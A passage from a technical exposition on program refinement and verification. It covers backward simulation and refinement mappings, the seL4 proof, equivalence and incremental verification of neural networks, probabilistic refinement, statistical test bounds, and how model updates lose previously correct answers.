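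A lazy implementation can postpone the choice. Its version of random only marks the stored value as undecided, and the next call of val picks an integer, stores it and returns it. Users cannot tell the difference, because they learn the integer only from val, and repeated calls of val still return the same integer.

Forward simulation fails here. After random, the lazy module is in the state "undecided", and L has to link that state to an integer the abstract module has already chosen, say 7. The lazy val may now return 4, but the abstract val can return only 7. Any other integer leads to the same problem.

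Backward simulation starts from the end of a run. L is a backward simulation if it meets three conditions:

1. L links every concrete state to at least one abstract state.
2. If L links an abstract state to a concrete starting state, the abstract state is a starting state too.
3. Whenever a concrete operation can go from c to c′ with some output, and L links a′ to c′, then L links c to some a from which the abstract operation can go to a′ with the same output.

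For any finite run of the concrete module, we can build a matching abstract run backwards, starting from an abstract state linked to the last concrete state. The third condition gives an abstract state for each earlier step, back to the beginning, where the second condition ensures that the abstract module could have started. The abstract module can therefore produce the same outputs.

For the lazy module, let L link "undecided" to every integer and each stored integer to itself. If val turns "undecided" into 4 and returns 4, the only abstract state linked to the new state is 4. The abstract state before the step can also be 4, since L links 4 to "undecided". For random, the abstract module can reach every integer from any state. The proof works because it fixes the abstract choice only after val has returned a value.

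How many such rules does one need? According to Lermer and Strooper, methods that link single states always need two for completeness, and forward and backward simulation together can prove every valid refinement in their setting. They credit Gardiner and Morgan with a single complete rule, which links conditions instead of states. It uses a function, rep, that turns each condition on abstract states into a condition on concrete states, and it requires that

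rep(wp(P, R)) implies wp(P′, rep(R)).

If rep(R) means "some linked abstract state satisfies R", this is the obligation from the averaging example. If rep(R) means "every linked abstract state satisfies R", the rule covers backward simulation. Gardiner and Morgan also allow other choices of rep that have certain properties. Lermer and Strooper also get one complete rule, by linking sets of states with each other.

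Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport instead used refinement mappings in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1991). A refinement mapping assigns one abstract state to each concrete state, so that every concrete step becomes either a permitted abstract step or no change. The averaging module has no such mapping, because s and n do not determine the bag. The remedy is to add a history variable, which records the past without influencing the program. If the concrete module also keeps the bag b as a history variable, the mapping can return b. Morgan and colleagues show that deleting such a variable afterwards is itself a data refinement.

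The lazy module needs a prophecy variable, which is set when random is called to the value that val will later return. Abadi and Lamport proved that, under three technical conditions, one can always add history and prophecy variables to a correct implementation so that a refinement mapping exists. One condition is that the visible behavior so far leaves only finitely many possibilities for the specification's hidden state, so the random module would have to draw from a finite range, such as 1 to 6.

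### The seL4 kernel

The best-known large application is the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory and decides which program runs next. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) uses forward simulation to prove that the kernel's C code refines an abstract specification.

An executable specification sits between the abstract specification and the C code. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, and the executable one settles this choice with a priority rule. The C code then replaces mathematical lists and functions with pointers and linked structures in memory.

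The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them for work specific to seL4 and the rest for tools and libraries. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and verification uncovered another 144. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

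### Learned representations

Klein and colleagues could state what each data structure represents because people had designed it. A learned component, whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from a written algorithm, comes with no such description. A feed-forward neural network passes a list of numbers through several layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights set during training, adds constants, then applies a fixed function to each result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

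Suppose the courier company trains a network to classify trips as fast or slow. The 200 numbers in one of the network's layers may well reflect traffic and hills, but nobody can write the formula that relates those numbers to the traffic they represent. Without that formula, the company cannot state the obligations that it could state briefly for the averaging module.

It can still compare inputs and outputs. A feed-forward network keeps no memory between calls, so two networks that give the same output for every input are equal as programs, regardless of their internals. For a component that remembers earlier calls, the comparison would have to cover every sequence of inputs. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note that people can at best partially specify what a network should do, whereas agreement with an older network is comparatively easy to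 formalize. Developers often want such agreement after pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller and faster.

For classification networks, the exact version is Top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to give their highest score to the same class for every input in a chosen region. The scores may differ. In effect, the existing network's classifications become the specification, so, as with the deterministic programs discussed earlier, a replacement can't change any of them. A pruned network can meet this requirement, but a retrained network that corrects even one mistake in the region does not.

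Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, as others had shown for agreement within a numerical tolerance. An input on which two networks disagree is easy to check once found, but no known algorithm can efficiently rule out such inputs in all cases.

A simple method computes bounds on each network's output and subtracts them. If both outputs lie between 0 and 1, it concludes that they differ by at most 1, even if the two networks are identical. Differential verification instead tracks the difference from layer to layer. If the networks have weights W₁ and W₂ at some layer, and the layer's inputs are x₁ and x₂, then

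W₁x₁ − W₂x₂ = W₁(x₁ − x₂) + (W₁ − W₂)x₂.

Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero, and it stays small if the weights are similar. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates this with two copies of a tiny network. The method computes a difference of exactly zero, which proves the copies equivalent.

The bounds on these differences are in effect a coupling invariant between the internal values of the old and new networks, and the proof is a forward simulation through the layers. The tool can find this invariant even if no one knows what the values represent. But the method depends on the two networks having matching layers and similar weights, so it suits pruning better than training from scratch, after which the same position in a layer may serve a different purpose.

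Teuber and colleagues' tool VeryDiff checked agreement within a tolerance faster than other tools, with median speedups above 10 in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, it was more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier. Tracking differences did not help with Top-1 equivalence. They argue that this limit is fundamental, because when two classes are nearly tied, a tiny difference in scores can change which one wins, so a bound on the difference does not show whether the networks choose the same class. They therefore propose a weaker property that requires agreement only where the classification is confident.

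Related work compares two runs of the same network. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, verify global robustness, which requires similar inputs to give similar outputs throughout a region and, like noninterference, is a condition on pairs of runs. Their tool SABRE splits a hard problem according to which run gives a neuron the larger value. On 817 problems, including some on aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and traffic signs, it solved more instances than the methods they compared it with, and was faster. They describe relational verification as much underexplored.

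Equivalence checking can be applied to large language models when the weights stay the same and only the surrounding program changes. For example, engineers may move a model to another software framework or spread its training over many machines. They can state the coupling invariant because they know how the pieces of a divided table of weights fit together. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks implementations of the same model in different frameworks. It also describes TrainVerify, which formally verifies distributed training and scales to frontier models by working in stages and shrinking the tables of numbers. Such tools detect mistakes in dividing or rearranging the computation, but they do not cover a model with new weights.

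### Reusing a proof after the weights change

If the company does have a formal property that every version of its network must satisfy, it can follow the acceptance rule and prove the property again after each update, but each new proof can take a long time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVAN, a tool that uses the proof for the old network to speed up the proof for the new one.

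IVAN builds on branch and bound, a common method for verifying neural networks. The verifier computes bounds on the output, which are imprecise when a ReLU's input may be positive or negative. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks one such ReLU and treats the two cases separately, building a tree of these choices. Splitting on every such ReLU would make the analysis exact, but k of them produce 2ᵏ cases, so success depends on choosing the right ones.

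In an example from Ugare and colleagues, a small network must keep its output at −14 or above. The first analysis guarantees only −21, so the verifier splits the problem into cases and needs nine analyses in total. Verifying a slightly changed network from scratch also takes nine. The verifier needs only five if it starts from the five final cases of the old proof, and three if it also drops the splits that had helped little. This reuse is safe because the verifier uses the old proof only to choose where to split, and analyzes every remaining case again with the new weights.

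IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs, and 3.8 times as fast on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Ugare and colleagues explain that programs are easier to reverify than networks because an edit to a program often affects only a small part and leaves the other proofs intact, while a weight update usually changes numbers across one or many layers. They prove that the old and new trees are identical if the weights change by less than a certain bound. With larger changes, the trees often remain similar, but this is not guaranteed.

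*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses results across queries that keep the network fixed but vary the property or the inputs. When the verifier finds that a combination of cases is impossible, it records the combination and skips it in later queries, under conditions that ensure soundness.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, study the reuse of intermediate results, also on a fixed network. A template gives a range for each number at some layer. If every number falls within its range, the remaining layers are certain to satisfy the property. In weakest-precondition terms, the template is a sufficient precondition for the rest of the network. If a new query stays within the template at that layer, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

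In a seven-layer network with a template after layer 2, each match saves about five sevenths of the work. If only one query in ten matches, the templates save about 7% of the total work, and building and searching them can easily take more work than that. Wider ranges would match more queries, but more ReLUs would then have inputs that could be either positive or negative, making the bounds too loose to prove anything.

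Das and colleagues studied these limits on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons each. The share of queries that templates could cover varied widely with the training method and the kind of query. Their tool FastCert estimates in advance whether templates will help and skips them if not. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

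## Probabilistic refinement and quantitative guarantees

Find rules out every route over 10 km. A program that meets this limit 95% of the time violates Find, and so does one that meets it half the time. To distinguish the two programs, both the specification and the definition of refinement must account for probability.

Suppose the courier company tries a randomized route finder, which samples routes and stops after a fixed time. For the trip from harbor to station it usually returns the river road, but sometimes it returns the 14 km ring road. For simplicity, assume these are its only two results.

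### Expectations in place of conditions

An expectation is a function that gives each state a non-negative number. For probabilistic programs, expectations replace true-or-false conditions. Every expectation here has an upper bound. For a program S and an expectation f, wp(S, f) gives, for each starting state, the average final value of f that S guarantees, where a run that never ends counts as zero.

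A condition R becomes the expectation [R], which pays 1 where R holds and 0 elsewhere. The average payment is then the probability that the program ends in a state satisfying R. Assignments and sequences follow the same rules as before, with f in place of the postcondition. Choices need new rules. If S ⊕[p] T runs S with probability p and T otherwise, then

wp(S ⊕[p] T, f) = p·wp(S, f) + (1 − p)·wp(T, f)

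wp(S ⊓ T, f) = the smaller of wp(S, f) and wp(T, f).

Angelic choice takes the larger of the two values. When all values are 0 or 1 and nothing is random, taking the smaller of two values is the same as logical "and", and the calculus reduces to Dijkstra's.

The guarantee depends on the order of the choices. Suppose the courier tosses a coin to choose between the river road and the old-town route, and a thief picks one of the two to watch. The expectation is 1 if the two roads differ and 0 if they match. If the thief picks last, the calculation, which works backward, starts with his choice. He can make the value 0 whichever road the courier is on, so the guarantee is 0. If the coin toss comes last, the expected value is ½ whichever road the thief watches, so the guarantee is ½. The calculus assumes that a demonic choice can depend on everything that happened before it.

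*Reasoning about probabilistic sequential programs in a probabilistic logic* (Ying, 2003) traces this kind of semantics to Dexter Kozen, who introduced it in the early 1980s for programs with probabilistic choice alone. Without demonic choice, a specification could not leave any decisions to the developer. Jifeng He, Seidel and McIver later restored demonic choice by mapping each starting state to a set of probability distributions over final states. Demonic choice selects a distribution from the set, and chance then determines the final state. *Probabilistic Predicate Transformers* (Morgan, McIver and Seidel) connected this model with expectations and identified the properties that distinguish real probabilistic programs. *Demonic, angelic and unbounded probabilistic choices in sequential programs* (McIver and Morgan) extended the theory to angelic choice.

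### Refinement as an inequality

S ⊑ T now means that

wp(S, f) ≤ wp(T, f), for every expectation f and every starting state.

For programs without angelic choice, this is equivalent to T allowing only distributions that S allows. It follows that S ⊓ T ⊑ S ⊕[p] T for every p, since an average is never below the smaller of its two terms. A developer may therefore settle an open choice by tossing a coin, fair or biased.

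Let S(0.90) be the specification that returns the river road with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the choice open:

S(0.90) = r := river ⊕[0.9] (r := river ⊓ r := ring).

The table shows what two programs, Random95 and Random97, guarantee for two different payments. Random95 returns the river road with probability 0.95, and Random97 returns it with probability 0.97. Otherwise, both return the ring road.

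| Program | Pays 1 for the river road | Pays 1 for the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| S(0.90) | 0.90 | 0 |
| Random95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Random97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Both programs refine S(0.90). If the river road pays at least as much as the ring road, the opponent in S(0.90) picks the ring road whenever he can, which is a tenth of the time. The programs pick it less often, so they pay at least as much as S(0.90) does. If the ring road pays more, the opponent always picks the river road, so S(0.90) guarantees only the lower payment, and no program here can pay less than that.

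But Random95 ⊑ Random97 is false. A café owner on the ring road who earns 1 whenever a courier passes is guaranteed an expected 0.05 per trip under Random95 but only 0.03 under Random97. The definition of refinement covers every expectation, including those that reward the wrong result, so this loss is enough to rule out refinement. Both programs can refine S(0.90) because it guarantees him nothing.

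### Why a random program cannot justify its own replacement

A deterministic program that always terminates has no refinement but itself among feasible programs without angelic choice. The same is true of programs that choose at random:

Suppose P terminates with probability 1 from every starting state and makes only probabilistic choices. If P ⊑ Q, where Q is feasible and has no angelic choice, then Q = P.

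To prove this, take any expectation f and a number b that f never exceeds. Then b − f is an expectation too, and it pays whatever f leaves over from b. For P, the two averages add up exactly:

wp(P, f) + wp(P, b − f) = b.

For Q, the guarantees for f and b − f add up to at most b, for two reasons. First, they never add up to more than the guarantee for the sum of f and b − f, because an opponent who faces the two separately can pick the worst outcome for each, but against their sum he has to make one choice for both. Ying lists this property as sub-additivity. Second, a feasible program cannot guarantee an average above b when no payment exceeds b. *Theory Transformers*, part of a formalization of the calculus in the Isabelle proof assistant, includes this limit in its definition of feasibility.

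Since P ⊑ Q, each of Q's two averages is at least as large as P's. P's two averages already add up to b, so neither of Q's can be larger. Therefore wp(Q, f) = wp(P, f), and since f was arbitrary, Q = P.

As in the deterministic case, the result depends on its assumptions. If a route finder crashes on a tenth of its runs, a developer can refine it by making those runs return something. If angelic choice is allowed, Random95 ⊔ Random97 refines both programs. It guarantees 0.97 to someone paid for the river road and 0.05 to the café owner. These add up to 1.02, which exceeds the proof's limit of b = 1.

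### Lower-bound specifications

The remedy is to compare each program with a specification that only sets a minimum. Replace 0.9 in the definition of S(0.90) by any probability p. Then

wp(S(p), f) = m + p·(f(river) − m),

where m is the smaller of f(river) and f(ring). The term in parentheses is never negative, so the guarantee never falls as p rises. This gives a chain of refinements:

S(0.90) ⊑ S(0.95) ⊑ S(0.97) ⊑ Random97.

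A company that runs Random95 under S(0.95) can now install Random97 and raise the specification to S(0.97). This is a proven improvement in the sense that everything users proved from S(0.95) still holds, and they can prove more.

It has improved the guarantee, but not necessarily the program. Suppose the incumbent actually returns the river road 99% of the time, but the company has proved only that it does so at least 95% of the time. A candidate proven to return it at least 97% of the time would raise the guaranteed minimum but could lower the actual rate.

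Real tasks have many correct and many wrong results. For such tasks, S(p) picks some correct result with probability p and any result otherwise, without specifying which. As with Morgan's specification statement, a single check is enough. If T always terminates, S(p) ⊑ T holds exactly when T gives a correct result with probability at least p from every starting state. To see that this condition suffices, take any expectation, and let c be its lowest value over correct results and l its lowest value over all results. S(p) guarantees an expected value of p·c + (1 − p)·l. T guarantees at least as much, because it gives a correct result with probability at least p and c is at least l. For the converse, take the expectation that is 1 for correct results and 0 for wrong ones. The same form of specification can express bounds on the probability of harm, with "harmless" in place of "correct".

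Because the bound holds from every starting state, it can be used to derive bounds for larger programs. If a dispatcher calls a program that refines S(0.95) for 20 trips, the guarantees multiply by the rule for sequences, so all 20 routes are correct with probability at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With S(0.97), the lower bound is about 54%.

Ying proposed grading refinement instead. His refinement index of S by T is the largest number k, up to 1, for which T always guarantees at least k times what S guarantees. Indices multiply along a chain, so a developer can bound the total loss over many steps. But the index does not single out improvements. The upgrade from Random95 to Random97 has an index of 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, because of the café owner. The downgrade back to Random95 has an index of 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98, so it counts as much closer to a refinement than the upgrade.

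### Games with a helper, an opponent and chance

A program with both angelic and demonic choices describes a game between a helper and an opponent. Back and von Wright proved that, for a program S without probabilistic choice, a starting state lies in wp(S, R) exactly when the helper has a winning strategy for reaching R.

Ying generalized this theorem to games with graded results, in which each move can carry a weight. A helper's move multiplies the payoff by its weight, while an opponent's move divides the payoff by its weight, with the result capped at 1. Ying proved that wp(S, f) is the best value the helper can guarantee however the opponent replies. His games contain no random moves, loops or recursion. He also suggests reading the weights as prices, which perhaps fits them better than reading them as probabilities.

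In *Results on the quantitative mu-calculus qMu*, McIver and Morgan use a logic whose formulas can describe games of unlimited length between a maximizing player, a minimizing player and a random process. They prove that, for finitely many states, the value the logic assigns to a formula equals the average winnings when both players play optimally. It makes no difference which player reveals a strategy first, and neither player gains by remembering earlier moves.

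In their main example, an investor may reserve shares at the start of any month and receives them a month later. The price lies between $0 and $10 and rises or falls by $1 each month. The probability of a rise tends to increase when the price is below $5 and decrease when it is above $5. A cap on the price starts at $10 and falls by $1 in half of all months, so waiting has a cost. If the investor waits, the market may bar him from reserving shares the next month, but never two months in a row.

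One plausible strategy is to wait until the price meets the falling cap. McIver and Morgan compared it with the best strategy, for a cap of $10 and an initial 50% chance of a rise. The amounts are average sale prices in dollars against the worst possible market.

| Starting price | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve now | 0.50 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 9.50 |
| Wait for the cap | 3.68 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.16 | 4.65 | 9.50 |
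| Best strategy | 4.16 | 4.88 | 5.52 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 9.50 |

The best strategy is to reserve once the expected price next month is at least the value of the whole game, which under these conditions means reserving at $6 or above. If a client instead wants only the highest probability of receiving shares worth at least $6, the investor should wait when the price is $6.

An angelic choice stands for all such strategies, because the helper may pick a different one for each expectation. To turn it into running code, a developer has to choose one strategy. That program achieves the best value for the developer's intended payoff, but it may do worse on others, so it need not refine the original game.

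### Where the input distribution enters

The network that classifies trips as fast or slow is deterministic. If it misclassifies even one trip, its probability of being correct from that starting state is 0, so it refines no S(p) with p above 0. When engineers call such a network 95% accurate, the probability comes from the inputs.

The calculus can express this by adding a program Draw, which picks a trip at random from a distribution D. The claim is then S(0.95) ⊑ Draw; Network. Draw models the company's customers and is not a component that anyone can install or repair. If the model is wrong, the proof remains valid but establishes nothing about the actual trips.

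Suppose 90% of trips go downtown, where the network is always right, and 10% go to the harbor, where it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1·0.5 = 95%. If the share of harbor trips rises to 40% and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls to 0.6 + 0.4·0.5 = 80%.

The accuracy we can still guarantee after such a change depends on what we know about the new distribution. The error rate is the sum of the frequencies of the misclassified trips, so if no trip has become more than k times as frequent, the new error rate is at most k times the old one. Here k is 4, so the bound is 4·5% = 20%, which is exactly the new error rate. If we know only that 30% of the probability has moved from some trips to others, accuracy can fall by at most 30 percentage points, to 65%. If the new distribution includes trips that never occurred under D, no finite k exists, so the first bound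 does not apply, and the network may misclassify every such trip.

A company that doesn't know the mix can let the opponent choose between drawing a downtown trip and drawing a harbor trip. The guarantee is then the smaller of 100% and 50%, and it holds for every mix because an average is never below its smallest term. The guarantee still depends on the distribution of trips within each district.

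A success probability averaged over inputs also can't be multiplied across repeated calls, unlike the guarantee for S(0.95), which held from every starting state. For example, 20 trips may each follow D but be correlated so that the network gets exactly one wrong in every batch. Each trip then has the usual 5% error rate, but the probability that all 20 are right is 0.

### Proven bounds and sampled bounds

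Proving that a network is right on 95% of trips requires a mathematical description of D and of the correct answers. The company usually has neither, so it runs tests instead. If it draws 1,000 trips independently from D and the network gets 970 right, the network's true accuracy q could still be below 97%.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, limits how misleading the sample can be. The probability that the observed share in n trips exceeds q by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% with n = 1,000 gives

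ε = √(ln 20 / 2000) ≈ 0.039.

The company can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that q is at least 0.970 − 0.039 = 0.931. Using the exact binomial distribution raises the bound to about 0.96, so the test supports S(0.95) under the exact method but not under the first. Both methods are valid, provided the company chooses between them before it sees the result.

The 95% describes the testing procedure, which produces a false claim at most 5% of the time. A correct proof has no such failure rate, so errors can build up over many replacements when the acceptance rule relies on tests, but not when it relies on correct proofs. If the company tries 20 candidates that all fall short of the specification, and each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

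To keep the total risk below 5%, the company can allow a risk of 2.5% for the first candidate and halve that allowance for each successive candidate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single test with a margin of 2 percentage points and a 5% risk requires 3,745 trips. Under the halving scheme, the twentieth candidate requires about 21,100, which is feasible for many systems. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trips required.

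Tests also cannot cover demonic choice, because they show only how the open choices turned out during the test. A later version of another component may settle those choices differently, and a proof covers every way of settling them.

In practice, one argument often uses both kinds of bound. For example, a proof about a program that sends data over a radio link may assume a measured message loss rate of 1%, so its conclusion is only as reliable as that measurement.

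### What current verifiers can check

Caesar is an open-source verifier for probabilistic programs. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) reports on five years of its development. The user writes a program, an expectation and a claimed lower or upper bound on its average value. Caesar works backward through the program with rules like those above and uses Z3, an automated prover, to check the resulting inequality. Caesar is built for claims like S(0.95) ⊑ T. Checking this claim requires one lower bound on the probability of a correct result and a proof that T terminates.

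One of its examples is a protocol that sends packets over an unreliable channel and gives up if any packet fails too many times in a row. With n packets and up to k attempts for each, the claim is that the protocol fails with probability at most

1 − (1 − 0.01ᵏ)ⁿ.

For 100 packets and two attempts each, this is just under 1%. The formula covers every n and k, whereas a test covers only the values someone tried.

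Loops are hard to verify, as they are in ordinary programs. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin until the first tail and counts the heads in c. To prove that it adds at most 1 to c on average, the user must supply an invariant, here an expectation that bounds the average final count from any point in the loop. Schröer and colleagues give Caesar the invariant c + 1. After one more toss, its average is ½(c + 2) + ½(c + 1) = c + 1.5, which is more than c + 1, so Caesar reports that the invariant may not be inductive. The invariant works if it is instead c + 1 while the tossing continues and c once it has stopped, because ½(c + 2) + ½c = c + 1.

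This form of induction is sound for upper bounds on the average value but can fail for lower bounds. For example, a loop that runs forever and does nothing has an average value of 0, but the constant 1 passes the analogous test for a lower bound because it stays the same in every round. Caesar therefore has other rules for lower bounds. One runs the loop for a fixed number of rounds and counts unfinished runs as 0, while others add conditions such as termination with probability 1. Caesar warns the user about unsound combinations of rules and bounds.

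No tool can decide all such questions. Deciding whether a probabilistic program terminates with probability 1 is even harder than the halting problem for ordinary programs. But for programs and expectations that use only linear arithmetic, some of Caesar's loop rules make verification decidable. On the benchmarks in *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs* (2023), which included loops with no fixed limit on iterations, verification took 0.2 seconds on average and 2.3 seconds at most. The paper also proves exact success probabilities for a randomized mutual exclusion protocol. Other researchers have since used Caesar to show that a randomized protocol for agreement between computers terminates with probability 1 under a fairness condition on scheduling.

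Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm need no invariants, because they explore every state, but they are limited to finite models. McIver and Morgan used PRISM to confirm their results for the investor. At the time, PRISM could resolve the open choices in a model only by having all of them maximize the expected result or all of them minimize it, so they had to export its tables and finish the calculation in another program. Caesar accepts both kinds of choice in the same program, and it can pass suitable programs to Storm.

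The tools offer less for learned components. Caesar samples directly only from discrete distributions. Users have approximated continuous ones with sums, but Schröer and colleagues expect machine learning software's heavy use of continuous sampling to be an obstacle. They also mention StatWhy, a tool that verifies programs for statistical hypothesis tests. The courier company could use StatWhy to check the program that analyzes its 1,000 test trips. It could use Caesar to prove what the dispatch program guarantees if the network is right with a stated probability, but that probability would still come from the test.

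## Why a higher average score is not a refinement

Developers of machine-learning models usually choose between two versions by average score. They run both on the same test inputs and install the one that does better. This is a performance ordering, a ranking of programs by average score over a distribution of inputs. If score(x, y) is the number of points that answer y earns on input x, and D(x) is the frequency of x, then the average for program P is

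average(P) = Σ D(x)·score(x, P(x)),

summed over all inputs x. Program Q ranks at least as high as P if average(Q) ≥ average(P).

A performance ordering ranks every pair of programs because any two numbers can be compared. Refinement leaves most pairs unranked because P ⊑ Q requires Q to guarantee, on every input, every postcondition that P guarantees there. If P ⊑ Q, then Q's guaranteed average is at least as high as P's for every score and input distribution. But a higher average does not imply refinement, as the courier company's trip classifier shows.

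Suppose the company tests its old network and a new one on 1,000 trips. The old one classifies 900 correctly and the new one 930.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The 20 trips in the first row are negative flips, inputs that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The new model also gets right 50 trips that the old model got wrong, and the two accuracies show only the net gain of 30. The accuracies would still be 90% and 93% if the new model had gained 30 trips and lost none, or gained 100 and lost 70.

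### When a better part makes a worse system

Suppose the company had found the old model's 100 errors and made a list of those trips with their correct classes. The system looks up each trip on the list and uses the model only if the trip isn't there. With the old model, the system classifies all 1,000 trips correctly.

Now the company installs the new model and keeps the list. The system still uses the list for the same 100 trips and gets them all right, so it gains nothing from the 50 of them that the new model has learned to classify. The new model handles the other 900 trips, which the list doesn't cover, and gets 20 of them wrong. The accuracy of the whole system therefore falls from 100% to 98%, although the model's own accuracy rose from 90% to 93%.

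Monotonicity ensures that F(P) ⊑ F(Q) whenever P ⊑ Q, but averages don't compose this way, since average(P) ≤ average(Q) does not imply average(F(P)) ≤ average(F(Q)). If all we know is that the model improved from 90% to 93%, we can conclude only that the system with the old list will score between 93% and 100%.

The company could write a new list for the new model's 70 errors. When the other parts of a system are themselves learned, the equivalent step is to retrain them. But *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one model can worsen the models that use its output, even after developers retrain them. This happened in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) had already noted that better output from the parts of an image-captioning system does not guarantee better captions.

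People who work with a model can serve as the fallback. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had workers label objects with advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept the advice or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but had a cost. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. Teams did better after an update that was compatible with the old version, but worse after one that introduced new errors. A worker who has learned when the old Marvin errs has no reason to press the button in cases where only the new one does.

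### How often updates lose correct answers

Yan and colleagues defined the usual measure, the negative flip rate, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), their paper on image classifiers. It is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of inputs, which is 20/1,000 or 2% for the courier company. Other researchers divide by the number of inputs that the old model got right, which gives 20/900 or 2.2%. The two rates differ much more when the old model is often wrong.

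Ordinary training naturally produces negative flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that training reduces the probability of error over all inputs without constraining any particular one. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips are most likely when developers add new classes. The new classes can reduce the margins by which the model separates the old ones, and a slight shift in a boundary can then turn even a confident correct answer into a wrong one.

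Language models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards. The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. "Gain" is the change in accuracy in percentage points, and "lost" is the share of the old model's correctly answered questions that the new model got wrong.

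| Update | MMLU-Pro gain | MMLU-Pro lost | GSM8K gain | GSM8K lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

We can infer almost nothing from the gain in score on MMLU-Pro about how many correct answers were lost. Qwen 2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly. Qwen 3 missed 365 of those but correctly answered about 428 that Qwen 2.5 had missed, for a net gain of only 2.1 points.

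Some of the 365 lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, offer a correction for this. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses then make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. If the new model has accuracy a′ and guesses independently, the expected share of flips due to chance is

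(1 − a)/(k − 1) · (1 − a′).

With a = 0.415, a′ = 0.436 and ten options per question, the correction is 3.7% of all questions. The 365 flips are 12.2% of all questions, so about 8.5% remain after subtracting the correction.

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to almost 30 cases of post-training, the further training that turns a general language model into an assistant, a reasoner or a specialist. They mostly found low to moderate losses, smaller than earlier research had suggested. The larger losses were often in questions about culture and general knowledge. They object to averages because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

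Random variation can also cause apparent flips, since a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model every question ten times and counted a change only if it exceeded what this variation would explain. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by 2.8 points. Accuracy reliably improved on 15.3% of the questions and reliably declined on 12.7%, so most of the changes canceled out in the average. Among the law questions, more got worse than better. A law firm with similar questions would have been worse off after the upgrade, even though the overall average rose.

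Cacioli also used Llama 3 and 3.1 to check how well a single run detects such changes. Single runs showed a change on 329 questions, but 83 of these had not changed reliably. They also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably. A count like Sheng and Lu's, which uses one answer per question, can therefore include questions that did not reliably change and miss others that did.

Negative flip rates vary widely among more recent commercial models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade how well a text answers a search query and compared the grades with human ones. With the same prompt, the negative flip rate was 2.3% for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and 28.0% for the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Yu and colleagues describe these rates as shares of the older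 model's correct grades, but their accuracy figures fit only if the rates are shares of all grades. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct grades would lower accuracy by about 16 points at most, but GPT-5 Mini's accuracy was more than 20 points lower. If the rates are shares of all grades, GPT-5 Mini got about half of the grades wrong that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

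With a second prompt, which had the model grade a text against a list of questions, the same GPT update flipped only 11.5% of grades, and accuracy rose slightly. A flip rate therefore depends on how a company uses a model as well as on the model itself.

### Relative correctness

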